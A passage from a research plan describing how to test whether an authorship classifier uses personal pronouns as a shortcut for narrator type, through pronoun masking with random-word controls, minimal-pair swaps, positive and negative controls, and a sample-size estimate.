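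The edit would mask only personal pronouns, including "my", "our" and "us", which the original list missed, and excluding words like "own" and "few". A tagger that takes context into account should find them. Each masked word should become a single token, and the training data should include sentences with the same token in random places so that it isn't unfamiliar. For comparison, the researcher would mask the same number of other words in each sentence, chosen to be about as common as the pronouns, and repeat this with 20 random selections. The main measure would be

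$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log p(a_i\mid x_i^{\text{other}})-\log p(a_i\mid x_i^{\text{pronoun}})\bigr]$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the correct author of sentence *i*, the first term is an average over the 20 selections and *N* is the number of sentences. A positive *D* means that losing pronouns does more harm than losing other common words. The researcher would write down the interpretation of each result in advance:

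| *D* in the unbalanced classifier | *D* in the balanced classifier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Near zero | The unbalanced classifier uses pronouns mainly to identify the type of narrator |
| Positive | Positive | Pronouns help in some way that doesn't depend on the type of narrator |
| Near zero | Near zero | Pronouns matter no more than other common words, if the confidence intervals exclude all but negligible effects |

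The second outcome could still reflect subject matter, such as how often an author writes about women. Masking "he" and "she" separately and comparing the effects would help check this.

Minimal pairs would provide a second test without any markers. In past-tense narration, "I took the lamp to my room" can become "He took the lamp to his room" without changing the verb, and the same is true of "was". The researcher would make the reverse change in third-person sentences, leaving out any in which the new pronoun would be ambiguous. Changing "I" to "he" should shift the unbalanced classifier's predictions towards authors whose training sentences were mainly in the third person. It should have no such consistent effect on the balanced classifier. Replacing other words in the same sentences, such as "lamp" with "candle", would show how much the predictions change with any substitution.

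As a positive control, the researcher could fine-tune the same model to distinguish first-person from third-person narration. If masking pronouns did not badly damage its performance, the edit probably missed some pronouns. As a negative control, the researcher could compare two of the random selections, which should give a *D* close to zero.

The researcher would fine-tune each classifier several times, but the number of novels is likely to be the main limitation. Suppose that masking pronouns lowers accuracy by two points more than masking other words does, and that a tenth of the sentences are classified correctly after one edit but not the other. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes about 2,000 independent sentences. If each withheld novel supplies 100 sentences and the effects within a novel have a correlation of just 0.01, it takes about 4,000 sentences, or 40 withheld novels,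 two from each of 20 authors. Using probabilities instead of labels should reduce the number needed, but finding enough authors who wrote at least two novels of each kind may still be the hardest part.
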